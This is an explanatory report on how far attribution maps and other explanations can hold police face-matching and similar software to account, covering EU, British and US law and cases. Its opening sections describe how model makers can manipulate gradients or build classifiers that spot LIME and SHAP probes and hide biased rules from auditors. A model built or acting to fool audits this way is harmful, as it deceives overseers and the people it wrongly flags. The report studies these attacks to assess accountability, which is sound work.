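A vendor can also leave the explanation method alone and change the model. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank whose lending model discriminates by sex:

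score = 0.9·sex + 0.1·income

The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), makes the discrimination obvious. Now the bank adds the customer's tax payments as a third input. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, 0.4·income − tax is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any decision:

score = 0.9·sex + 400.1·income − 1,000·tax

Sex now seems negligible compared with income and tax, but the bank treats every customer exactly as before. The gradient correctly describes what would happen if income changed and tax did not, but this never happens to a real customer.

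Photographs give a network's maker far more room to manipulate explanations. Almost all possible combinations of pixel values look like noise, and training fixes the network's outputs only for the tiny share that look like real pictures. Gradients mostly measure the effect of changes that lead away from real pictures, where the maker can choose the network's behaviour freely. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on real data and almost any gradient map its maker wants. Their proof also covers gradient times input and LRP with the epsilon rule, and they built such networks for image classification. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) had earlier shown that a network can be altered so that its explanations highlight different parts of the picture, with very little loss of accuracy.

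Access to the weights does not help here, because an expert who had every parameter of the bank's model would calculate the same innocent-looking gradient. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that corresponds to realistic changes in the input. This made the maps much harder to manipulate, but it requires a good description of which changes are realistic.

LIME and SHAP have a related weakness, because the altered copies they send to a model do not look like real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that recognise these copies and apply a harmless rule to them, but apply a biased rule to real cases. One experiment used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, collected to study COMPAS, a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. The classifier labelled defendants as high or low risk purely by race,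 but Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race as important.

Researchers have had some success in detecting these tricks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and describes a test that always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that detection can't eliminate the problem in general. According to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), manipulation remains possible as long as auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. When inspecting it, they would also have to check its decisions on realistic cases, since the bank's gradient misleads even someone who can read the weights.

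All of this establishes what a dishonest maker could do. It isn't evidence that any police supplier has done it.

### When no one needs to lie

A vendor can mislead a customer without falsifying anything, by picking a favourable explanation from many defensible ones. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument on this freedom in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue. The engineers have every reason to choose the most informative explanation, while the bank has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to contest.

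The bank has many possible explanations to choose from because it can select the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. On a standard credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed. In a toy example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to the other.

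A vendor can't easily show that its explanations are reliable by publishing a faithfulness score, because it can also choose the test. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on film reviews and could make any of them rank first by changing the test. One ranked first when the test deleted important words, another when it replaced them with plausible alternatives, and the third when it blanked out the unimportant ones.

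Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. Checking whether an explanation fits the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can query it can look for discrimination without the explanation.

A vendor's map can still suggest which edits to try, as the heat map did for the horse classifier's source tag. But a misleading map would lead the examiner away from the fault, so the examiner should also edit regions the map leaves blank.

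### Vendor, force and suspect

Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a system as one party, on the grounds that their interests usually align. Their argument needs some adjustment for police purchasing, because a police force and its supplier are separate organisations, and the person the software matched is a third party.

The force and the vendor both want accurate matches, and they largely cooperate while setting up a system or looking into an obvious malfunction. They cooperate less when the vendor could lose the contract over a fault, or when they dispute who is responsible for a wrongful arrest. The vendor then has a reason to prefer an attribution map that links the error to a poor photograph over one that links it to a weakness in its software.

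When a suspect challenges a match, the force may side with the vendor. The force wants to defend its arrest and the vendor its product, so both benefit from an explanation that makes the match look sound. This is the adversarial setting that Bordt and colleagues describe, with the force and the vendor both in the position of the bank.

A police force is also better placed than a suspect to catch a false explanation. Bordt and colleagues note that a single explanation can build trust only if the person giving it expects to keep dealing with the recipient, and so has something to lose by lying. A force may deal with its vendor for years and collect thousands of scores and maps. If the maps repeatedly highlight the eyes but covering the eyes barely changes the scores, the force has good grounds to demand an answer. Several forces with the same software could pool their results. A suspect normally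 sees one match and one explanation, and Le Merrer and Trédan proved that detection is impossible in that case.

Outside testing reduces reliance on the vendor's account, because the tester chooses the photographs and measures the errors. The National Physical Laboratory found this way, without heat maps, that the Cognitec software performed differently across racial groups. Testers should use ordinary photographs or realistic edits as far as possible. Slack and colleagues' classifiers could behave well under examination only because the test inputs looked different from real cases.

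Testing has limits too. A group's error rate doesn't show why the system made a particular match, and a test is informative only if the vendor supplies the version the police use.

### Proving which model produced the explanation

Cryptography can help establish which model gave an answer without revealing its weights. The vendor first publishes a **commitment**, a short string calculated from the weights. The string reveals nothing about them, but it ties the vendor to one model because the vendor can't later find different weights that fit it. A **zero-knowledge proof** then convinces someone else that a calculation with those weights gave a certain result. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how an insurer might use such a proof to show that its secret claims model is accurate on data chosen by an auditor.

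Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to LIME explanations. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company commits to its weights and to a secret random number. The network's architecture is public.
2. The customer sends an input and a second random number. The two numbers together determine the altered copies that LIME will use, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The company returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof.
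4. The customer checks the proof, which fails if the company used other weights or ran LIME incorrectly.

This prevents the company from deciding with one model and explaining another. If it also commits to LIME's settings beforehand, it can't adjust them to suit a particular case.

The proof doesn't show that LIME represents the model faithfully, or that the company's original settings were sensible. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't stop a company from committing to a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built would pass, since their misleading explanations are correct LIME results for the committed model.

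Preventing that would require a proof of how the company trained the model. Researchers are developing such proofs for several kinds of model, including boosted decision trees in *ZKBoost* (2026) and language models in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Such a proof can show that a model was trained on a committed dataset by a stated procedure, but not whether the dataset was any good.

Generating and checking the proofs takes modest time for tiny models. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 16 units and between 14 and 23 inputs, so each had fewer than 700 parameters. On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. A version of LIME that first looks for the nearest input with a different decision took 4.85 minutes. Rounding the weights to suit the cryptography lowered the networks' accuracy by about one percentage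 point.

Image networks commonly have millions of parameters, and these experiments don't show how much computation a proof for one would need. A police force also needs such proofs least for methods like LIME, which only require querying the model. In these tests LIME used 300 altered copies of each input, so a force that could make 300 queries could calculate an explanation itself, although it would have no guarantee that the same model answered every query. A proof would be more useful for back-propagation maps, which the force can't calculate without the parameters, but *ExpProof* doesn't cover them.

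## What must European and British police be able to explain, and what must suppliers give them?

The two main European laws on police software are the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation on AI products and their use, and the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law on how police handle personal data in criminal matters. Both set out what people must be able to understand or obtain, but neither names an explanation technique such as heat maps or back-propagation. A police force therefore needs access to the inside of its supplier's network only for duties it cannot meet with documents and queries, and it could meet most of them that way.

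The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A police force that buys face-matching software is normally a deployer.

### Which police systems count as high-risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists in Annex III. Point 1 includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. This covers a retrospective search for the face in a CCTV image, but not a check that one person is who they claim to be. As the European Commission's *Biometrics* notes, point 1 covers only uses that the law permits, and the Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places.

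Point 6 covers five uses in law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, polygraphs and similar tools, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling people during investigations.

Systems that detect objects, including weapons, fall outside both points, according to the European Commission, although adding biometric functions could bring such a system under the high-risk rules. If a force's weapon detector mistakes a banana for a handgun, those rules therefore don't entitle the force to information about why.

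A deepfake detector that police use to authenticate evidence fits under point 6, because it evaluates that evidence's reliability. Report-drafting tools are harder to place. A tool that only turns a transcript into prose does none of the five things, but it would do one of them if it also rated a witness's credibility. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting evidence files into categories, unless they profile people.

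### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, these are the dates for the listed police uses:

| Provisions | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality of what authorities obtain (Article 78) | 2 August 2025 |
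| Authorities' access (Article 74) and a person's right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of providers and deployers (Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26) for new systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for unchanged older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Whether a system counts as "older" depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model in the EU, not on when a particular force bought its copy. A force could buy a face matcher in 2029 and still have to wait until August 2030 for the new duties to apply, provided the vendor sold the first copy before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. A vendor that retrains its network therefore has an obvious reason to argue that the change is not significant.

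The Omnibus did not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but it may not yet cover older systems. The exemption for those systems applies to the whole Act except the banned practices. Read literally, it exempts their operators from Article 86 until the system's design changes or until 2030. On that reading, the right would cover hardly any of the systems that could lead to someone being arrested today after a face match.

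The wording favours the literal reading, but the purpose of the rule is a fair argument against it. The European Parliament and Council explain the delay by providers' need for time and the cost of certification, and a police force needs neither extra time nor certification to explain an arrest. A court would have to settle the question.

### What the instructions must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the consolidated text of the Act's rule on information for deployers, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's capabilities for providing "information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose product has no explanation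 function can plausibly leave that item out.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it correctly interpret its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

An officer who sees a similarity score of 0.83 needs to know that it does not mean an 83% chance that the faces belong to the same person. The officer also needs to know the threshold and how often the software returns a wrong candidate above it when the right person is missing from the database. The National Physical Laboratory measured error rates of this kind for Cognitec's software without using its weights. Good documentation would therefore give officers most of what they need to interpret a score, and a heat map could make their interpretation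 worse if they misread it.

The case for explaining individual outputs is stronger with a deepfake detector, because its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it called one video fake because of the file format. The operator can test this directly by saving the video in another format and running the detector again. White-box access might have led the operator to suspect the format sooner, but neither article makes that access a condition of selling the product.

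Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Police are among the groups most likely to need this check, but EU or national lawmakers who consider it disproportionate can waive it for them.

### Technical access is for providers

Article 25 has the most promising wording for anyone who wants gradients. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on the necessary information, "technical access and other assistance". According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, the aim is to let providers who depend on suppliers comply with the Act.

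Suppose one company licenses a face-matching network from another and builds it into a search product for police. The two companies need the agreement, but the police force that buys the product is not a party to it and gains no access from it.

A force can become a provider, however, if it develops its own search system around a licensed network and puts it into service. It also becomes one if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. In these last three cases, the original provider must cooperate. Since the Omnibus, this duty explicitly includes providing technical documentation, known failure modes and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider is exempt from the duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, which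 a vendor can do simply by adding a sentence to its terms.

The Omnibus also made breaches of these cooperation duties subject to fines, but suppliers still only have to give access that is necessary for compliance. If a provider can meet Articles 13 and 14 with error rates and occlusion tests, its supplier can argue that access to the weights is unnecessary. The provider could respond that the text refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but attribution methods give conflicting results, so it is hard to claim that any one of them is generally acknowledged.

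Becoming a provider to get a heat map also creates a lot of extra work, because the force takes on the provider's other duties, including technical documentation and risk management.

### What the force owes the person it matched

Article 26 requires the force, as a deployer, to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the automatic logs under the force's control for at least six months. The force must document each retrospective face search in the police file. It may not use a search result as the sole basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

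None of this requires an attribution, but an expert could produce one later only if the logs preserve the exact photograph, the software version, the threshold and the original score. Keeping the logs for six months may not be enough, since a case can take longer than that to reach trial.

For some targeted searches, Article 26 requires the force to request approval within 48 hours. The request must go to a judge or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. No approval is needed for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exception can cover running an unknown face from CCTV footage through a database, though that is probably the search that most needs an outside check.

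Article 86 gives a person affected by a deployer's decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role ..." in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

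A force could tell the person arrested that the software ranked their photograph third of 40 candidates with a score of 0.71, that two officers compared the faces and chose theirs, and that a shop assistant then identified them. This explains the system's role and the main elements of the arrest, using only facts from the force's own records. The "main elements" in Article 86 are those of the deployer's decision, not the network's calculation, though one could argue that an explanation isn't meaningful unless it says why the software gave 0.71. If a court wanted more, covering parts of the photograph and recording how the score changes would be a more natural next step than demanding the network's weights.

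EU or national law can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, which matters a great deal in criminal investigations. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Other EU law gives people subject to police decisions less of a right to an explanation than it gives a bank's customers.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which covers banks and most other organisations, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When police process data to investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. Its right of access covers the data, its purpose and its recipients, but does not mention the logic involved. Article 11 of the Directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless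 the law authorises them with safeguards that include human intervention. A recital in the Directive's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Member states may give people stronger protection.

Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't fill this gap. It requires most deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but for law enforcement it refers to Article 13 of the Directive. That article mostly requires general information, such as who controls the data and where to complain, and states can withhold some of it to protect an investigation.

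### What supervisors can inspect

Supervisors have much better access than police forces or suspects. Under Article 74, data protection authorities or equally independent bodies supervise the police systems on the high-risk list. Providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote interface. Supervisors can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing based on the provider's data and documentation has failed or proved insufficient.

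Article 74 does not mention parameters, and an authority that obtained only the source code could not calculate attributions. It might instead use the EU's general product-safety powers, which include access to a product's embedded software when an assessment requires it.

The Act does mention parameters in Annex VII, which covers outside assessment before a system goes on sale. The annex allows the assessor to obtain the trained model "including its relevant parameters", again as a last resort and on a reasoned request. Providers of biometric systems must go through this assessment unless they can rely on harmonised standards or official specifications, and for police systems the supervisory authority acts as the assessor. So the law's clearest route to white-box access is for a regulator examining a face matcher before sale. For the other police uses on the list, providers carry out their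 own assessments.

The authority keeps most of what it learns to itself. Article 78 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) discusses this arrangement as "qualified transparency", meaning that oversight bodies may examine protected information but must keep it confidential. Their oversight can expose a fault in the software, but it doesn't give the force or the suspect an attribution map of the disputed match. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documentation through the supervisory authority.

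Article 74 already applies, but the provider's duty to write the technical documentation has been postponed to December 2027. An authority that asks today may therefore find that the most useful document doesn't exist yet.

### The Court of Justice on secret calculations

Three rulings by the EU's highest court bear on how much a supplier can keep to itself. Two of them concern credit scores.

In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had taken the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the customer could be left without an explanation, because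 the agency could disclaim the decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Police who buy closed software are in much the same position as that lender. The ruling doesn't bind them directly, since it interprets the GDPR. But Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a court could extend the reasoning to it. The outcome would depend mainly on how officers use the candidate list. If they nearly always accept the top face, they draw strongly on the score, but if they compare the faces carefully and often reject the top one, that would suggest they don't. Even if the argument succeeded, the Directive's safeguards would apply, not the GDPR's right to information about the logic.

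In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

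This nearly describes a perturbation method. Handing over the parameters could fail the test, because a file with millions of numbers is less intelligible than a formula.

The credit agency also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. National law may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This second part of the ruling applies to police only by analogy, for the same reason as *SCHUFA*. It still weakens any general claim that commercial secrecy is enough to refuse disclosure, because it shows that a judge can examine a secret without publishing it.

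The third ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* from June 2022, concerns law enforcement directly. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the rules under which authorities screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The EU directive on passenger data requires authorities to use "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention and review. It added that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy.

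The ruling interprets the passenger-data directive in the light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, rather than relying on the GDPR. The Charter binds police whenever they apply EU law. The ruling's ban is limited to passenger screening and to systems that change their own criteria during use, which a face matcher doesn't do if its weights stay fixed between updates.

The Court's reasoning about opacity also applies to networks with fixed weights, which can be just as hard to understand. The Court required that people be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the person, except where state security is at risk. This is the European rule that comes closest to requiring white-box access. But even with all the weights, a judge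 would find no list of criteria in a neural network, and a heat map does not provide one. A strict court might therefore forbid a system instead of ordering an attribution.

### Bridges and the supplier's secret data

The AI Act and the rulings above all came after Britain left the EU, so they do not bind British courts. The leading British case is *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in August 2020.

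Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, objected to South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The force had used it in a shopping street shortly before Christmas 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018, where Bridges was protesting. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and NEC's NeoFace Watch software compared them with a watchlist. The software almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 and appealed on five grounds.

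He won on three grounds. The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy lacked a proper legal basis. It also found the force's data protection assessment defective because the force had wrongly concluded that there was no such problem. The third ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court rejected his arguments that the two deployments were disproportionate and that it should rule against the force over a separate policy document.

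The equality ground depended on what the force knew about its software. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave expert evidence for Bridges, explained that face recognition can be biased if its training data under-represents some groups, and that the force could not assess this without information about the data. A witness from the supplier's side stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide spread of ethnic groups, but the details were commercially confidential.

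The force offered its own figures from an officer's review of 290 alerts, in which 124 of the 188 alerts for men and 84 of the 102 for women were false. The officer attributed much of the difference to women on the watchlist whose faces resembled many others, and saw no sign of bias. But the review covered only people who had triggered an alert. The software had deleted everyone else's data, so nobody could calculate what proportion of the women or Black people who walked past had been wrongly flagged.

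The Court of Appeal found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not biased. It did not find that the software was biased. The judges thought the manufacturer's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not discharge the force's own "non-delegable" duty. Having an officer check every alert before anyone acted on it was not enough either, because people also make mistakes and the duty concerned what the force should have found out beforehand.

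So under *Bridges*, the police force bears the consequences of a supplier's secrecy. The ruling gives the force no right to make a supplier open its files, but a force that cannot get an answer may be unable to use the product lawfully. The ruling's reference to independent verification also leaves the force a way to comply without those files. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NEC's software on volunteers. The laboratory reported in 2023 that at a threshold of 0.6 or above, there was no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups, while at lower settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. The laboratory got this result by running photographs through the system. It was more useful than the training data would have been, because the forces could use it to choose a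 setting.

### British rules since 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules on automated decisions, including those for police, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. People subject to a significant decision of this kind must receive information about it and be able to contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't specify a technique for explaining the decision. Police can set some of these safeguards aside to protect an investigation if a human promptly reconsiders the decision. The safeguards don't apply when officers genuinely assess a list of candidate faces.

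In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies. At the time, forces relied on their common-law powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law and police guidance. The proposals included clearer rules on which offences justify which uses, more senior approval for more intrusive uses, and a single regulator that could set standards for accuracy and bias. The consultation closed in February 2026. The proposals create no duties for suppliers unless Parliament or a regulator turns them into rules.

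The laboratory's findings on the Cognitec software became public at the same time. The Home Office responded that it had already bought a replacement algorithm, in which independent tests had found no statistically significant bias. Ministers also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use retrospective searches. In January 2026, the government's white paper on police reform added a plan for a public register of the AI tools that forces use and the steps they have taken to check them.

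All these measures rely on testing and documentation, which could reveal that a product makes more mistakes with one group of people. A regulator could then keep that product out of use. A person wrongly matched by an approved product would still have to ask the force what happened in their case, and British law gives that person no general right to an attribution.

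## What can defendants in the United States learn about a closed system?

In the United States, someone accused of a crime can ask about police software through discovery, the stage before trial when prosecutors hand evidence to the defence. The Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, including anything that undermines a witness. New Jersey's court rules go further and cover relevant material in general. In June 2026 that state's Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose what face recognition software the police used and how they used it, but don't yet have to disclose its source code.

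### Two searches for one face

Justice Fasciale's opinion in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) recounts the investigation of the fatal shooting of Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021. Police showed an informant a video recorded two blocks away a few minutes before the shooting. The informant knew one of the men in it as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. An officer saved the account's profile photograph, submitted it to a face-search tool shared by police in New York and New Jersey, and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles.

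The tool had in fact produced two lists of ten possible matches. Miles was eighth on the first, and five different images of him took the top five places on the second. Lerer (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, written for the state's public defenders, writes that NEC's software produced the first list and Rank One's produced the second.

The informant later identified Miles as Fat Daddy from a police photograph. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in pictures from a grocery shop, taken about 90 minutes before the shooting. None of these people saw the shooting, and no video shows it.

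### Thirteen requests

Miles's lawyer asked for the same thirteen items that a New Jersey appeal court had granted in a robbery case, *State v. Arteaga* (Mawla, 2023). New York police had searched with a still from a shop's camera and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked his photograph out of separate sets of six. Prosecutors planned to use only these identifications at trial, but the judges held that Arteaga had to be able to test the search as well. If the search had produced the wrong man, the witnesses would have had no picture of the robber to choose. The judges ordered prosecutors to provide everything still missing from the list, including the source code.

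Arteaga never got the material. According to Lerer, prosecutors said they could not obtain it, and Arteaga pleaded guilty and received a sentence he had almost finished serving.

The trial judge in Miles's case ordered the same thirteen items. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that every defendant is automatically entitled to all of them, and divided them up as follows:

| Request | Result in *Miles* |
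|---|---|
| 1. Software's name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Not on the present record |
| 3. Facial measurements used, and their weights | Not specifically addressed |
| 4. Error rates and how someone calculated them | Disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| 5. Results in tests by NIST, the US standards institute | Disclose |
| 6. Original photograph submitted | Disclose |
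| 7. Edited copies and a list of the edits | Disclose |
| 8. Matching database photograph and its score or rank | Partly supplied already |
| 9. Explanation of the ranks or scores | Disclose |
| 10. List of candidates with their scores | Partly supplied already |
| 11. Details of the database | Disclose basic information |
| 12. Operator's report | Disclose |
| 13. Operator's name and training | Disclose |

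The Court held that this information could help Miles question the identifications, criticise the investigation and point to other suspects. It added that in most cases defendants will need such basic information for a fair trial.

However, the Court reversed the part of the order covering the source code because the trial judge had not asked whether the code was a trade secret or whether Miles needed it. No expert had explained what the defence would do with it, and Miles's lawyer told the Court, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." Miles can ask again if he shows a "particularized need" for the code or other proprietary information.

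A more immediate obstacle is that the records may not exist. Silberman (2025) says in *Brief on Behalf of Tybear Miles* that the shared face-recognition unit told prosecutors it had "no file" on the search. The state police found no record of a request either. The Supreme Court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if prosecutors can't produce what they must disclose. Lerer suggests that a judge could tell jurors they may draw conclusions from the missing material, exclude related evidence or, at the extreme, dismiss the charges.

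### The missing list of measurements

The third request was for the "measurements, nodal points, or other unique identifying marks" that the software uses and the weight it gives each one. This suits older software, which, as Lerer explains, mapped the distances between facial features. Newer software uses a neural network's embedding. Each number in the embedding can depend on pixels all over the face, and training doesn't give any of the numbers a meaning such as "distance between the eyes". A vendor could truthfully reply that it has no list of such measurements.

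Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted his own brief, reached much the same conclusion. *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State* (Signorelli, 2026) quotes his view that neither the source code nor the list of measurements "would be particularly useful", because people can't readily interpret these networks.

The closest available substitute for a list of measurements is an attribution, but it applies to only one pair of photographs, whereas the list would apply to every search. Explaining why the five images of Miles appeared on the second candidate list would take five calculations with Rank One's network, and explaining why he ranked eighth on the first candidate list would require NEC's network.

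Lerer says the defence needs to know whether a shadow or blemish in a photograph raised Miles's score. An attribution map could help an expert find such a mark, but to test its effect, the expert would only need to edit it out and compare the faces again.

### From DNA software to a network's weights

The test for particularized need comes from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 appeal decision that Fasciale also wrote, while on a lower court. Prosecutors wanted an expert to testify that the defendant's DNA was present, based on results from a new program for analysing complex DNA samples. The defence wanted to check the program's source code.

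Under *Pickett*, whoever wants to keep information secret must first show good reason, for example that it is a trade secret. The defendant must then show a need for it. Fasciale lists what a judge should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court could protect the company's intellectual property, for example with an order that limits who sees the material;
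- anything else that matters in the particular case.

The defendant in *Pickett* met this test. The judges reasoned that source code is "a human-made set of instructions that may contain bugs, glitches, and defects", so an outsider has to check that it correctly implements the science. That argument applies less well to a network's weights, because training sets them and an expert has no formula to check each number against. A defendant would have to argue instead that an expert needs the weights for a particular calculation, such as an attribution.

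The rational-basis requirement would probably be the hardest to meet, because a judge could ask why the expert can't just edit the photographs and run the search again. The specificity requirement should be easier. The request should name the weights file for the version the police used, the network's design, and the steps that prepare each photograph. A request for "source code" might not cover the weights.

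To protect the vendor, a judge could have the expert run the calculations on the vendor's computer and take away only the results. A few maps would also reveal far less than unlimited access would. The defendant's argument would be strongest if the face search were the only evidence linking them to the crime.

### Investigative lead or hidden evidence?

The prosecutors in *Miles* mainly argued that the search was only a lead. Signorelli argues that its reliability is not at issue because they don't intend to mention it at trial. The informant had also supplied details of Fat Daddy's girlfriend, her address and her car, which could have led police to Miles anyway. Signorelli calls it close to absurd to suggest that the software caused Miles's own sister to misidentify him. The defence already had the candidate lists and could ask officers why they hadn't investigated anyone else on them.

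Disler and Reilly (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*, compare the software to a confidential informant, whose identity police can often keep secret. They warn that small police forces don't own the source code and may be unable to get it, and that vendors might refuse to release it or stop selling to police. The police chiefs would allow access to the code only in rare cases, such as when an expert relies on the software or it produces an uncorroborated lead.

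Lerer uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. If an informant had named Miles, prosecutors would have had to disclose information about that person's reliability, even if other witnesses identified him later. She also points out that investigators commonly run these searches without a threshold, so the software returns candidates even if the right person isn't in the database. Someone then has to reject all the wrong ones. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each face, the chance of at least one mistake in a list of 50 strangers is:

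1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. Even accurate software creates a risk, because it is good at finding innocent people who look like the culprit, and a witness may mistake them for the culprit too. Civil liberties groups write in EPIC's *State v. Miles* (2025) that errors in face searches have led to numerous wrongful arrests.

All five images of Miles in the database ranked above everyone else's on the Rank One list, so he would have come first even if the database had held only one of them. This weakens Lerer's argument that the number of images skewed the results against him. Having more images does give a person more chances to appear, though, and the extra images took up four places that other people could have filled. That matters if the defence wants to point to another suspect.

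The prosecutors are right that the sister didn't need software to recognise her brother, but recognising him in a shop 90 minutes earlier doesn't show that he was the gunman. The jury may also want to know why police pursued him and not the other men nearby. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the software's name, the candidates' scores or the operator's notes, since none of these would let a competitor copy the product, though it is a much better reason to withhold the weights.

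Courts elsewhere have also ruled in cases where prosecutors relied on the search itself. In *State v. Archambault* (2024), which Signorelli describes, a Minnesota judge heard from experts and excluded a face match because the program did not "consistently and reliably produce accurate results". In *United States v. Delisfort* (2025), a military case, prosecutors had no other way to identify the defendant and never handed over the list of other candidates. After this and other failures, the court dismissed the case, though prosecutors could bring it again.

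### What could a defence expert do with each kind of access?

**Error rates** would help an expert judge how much weight to give the disagreement between NEC's software and Rank One's. If one program made far fewer mistakes on photographs like the Instagram picture, its list would deserve more weight. The expert would need error rates for the versions police used in 2021 and for searches without a threshold.

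An expert with only the source code could find a mistake in how the software handles several images of one person, and that mistake could change the list it returns. The expert would still need the weights to reproduce the scores or calculate an attribution.

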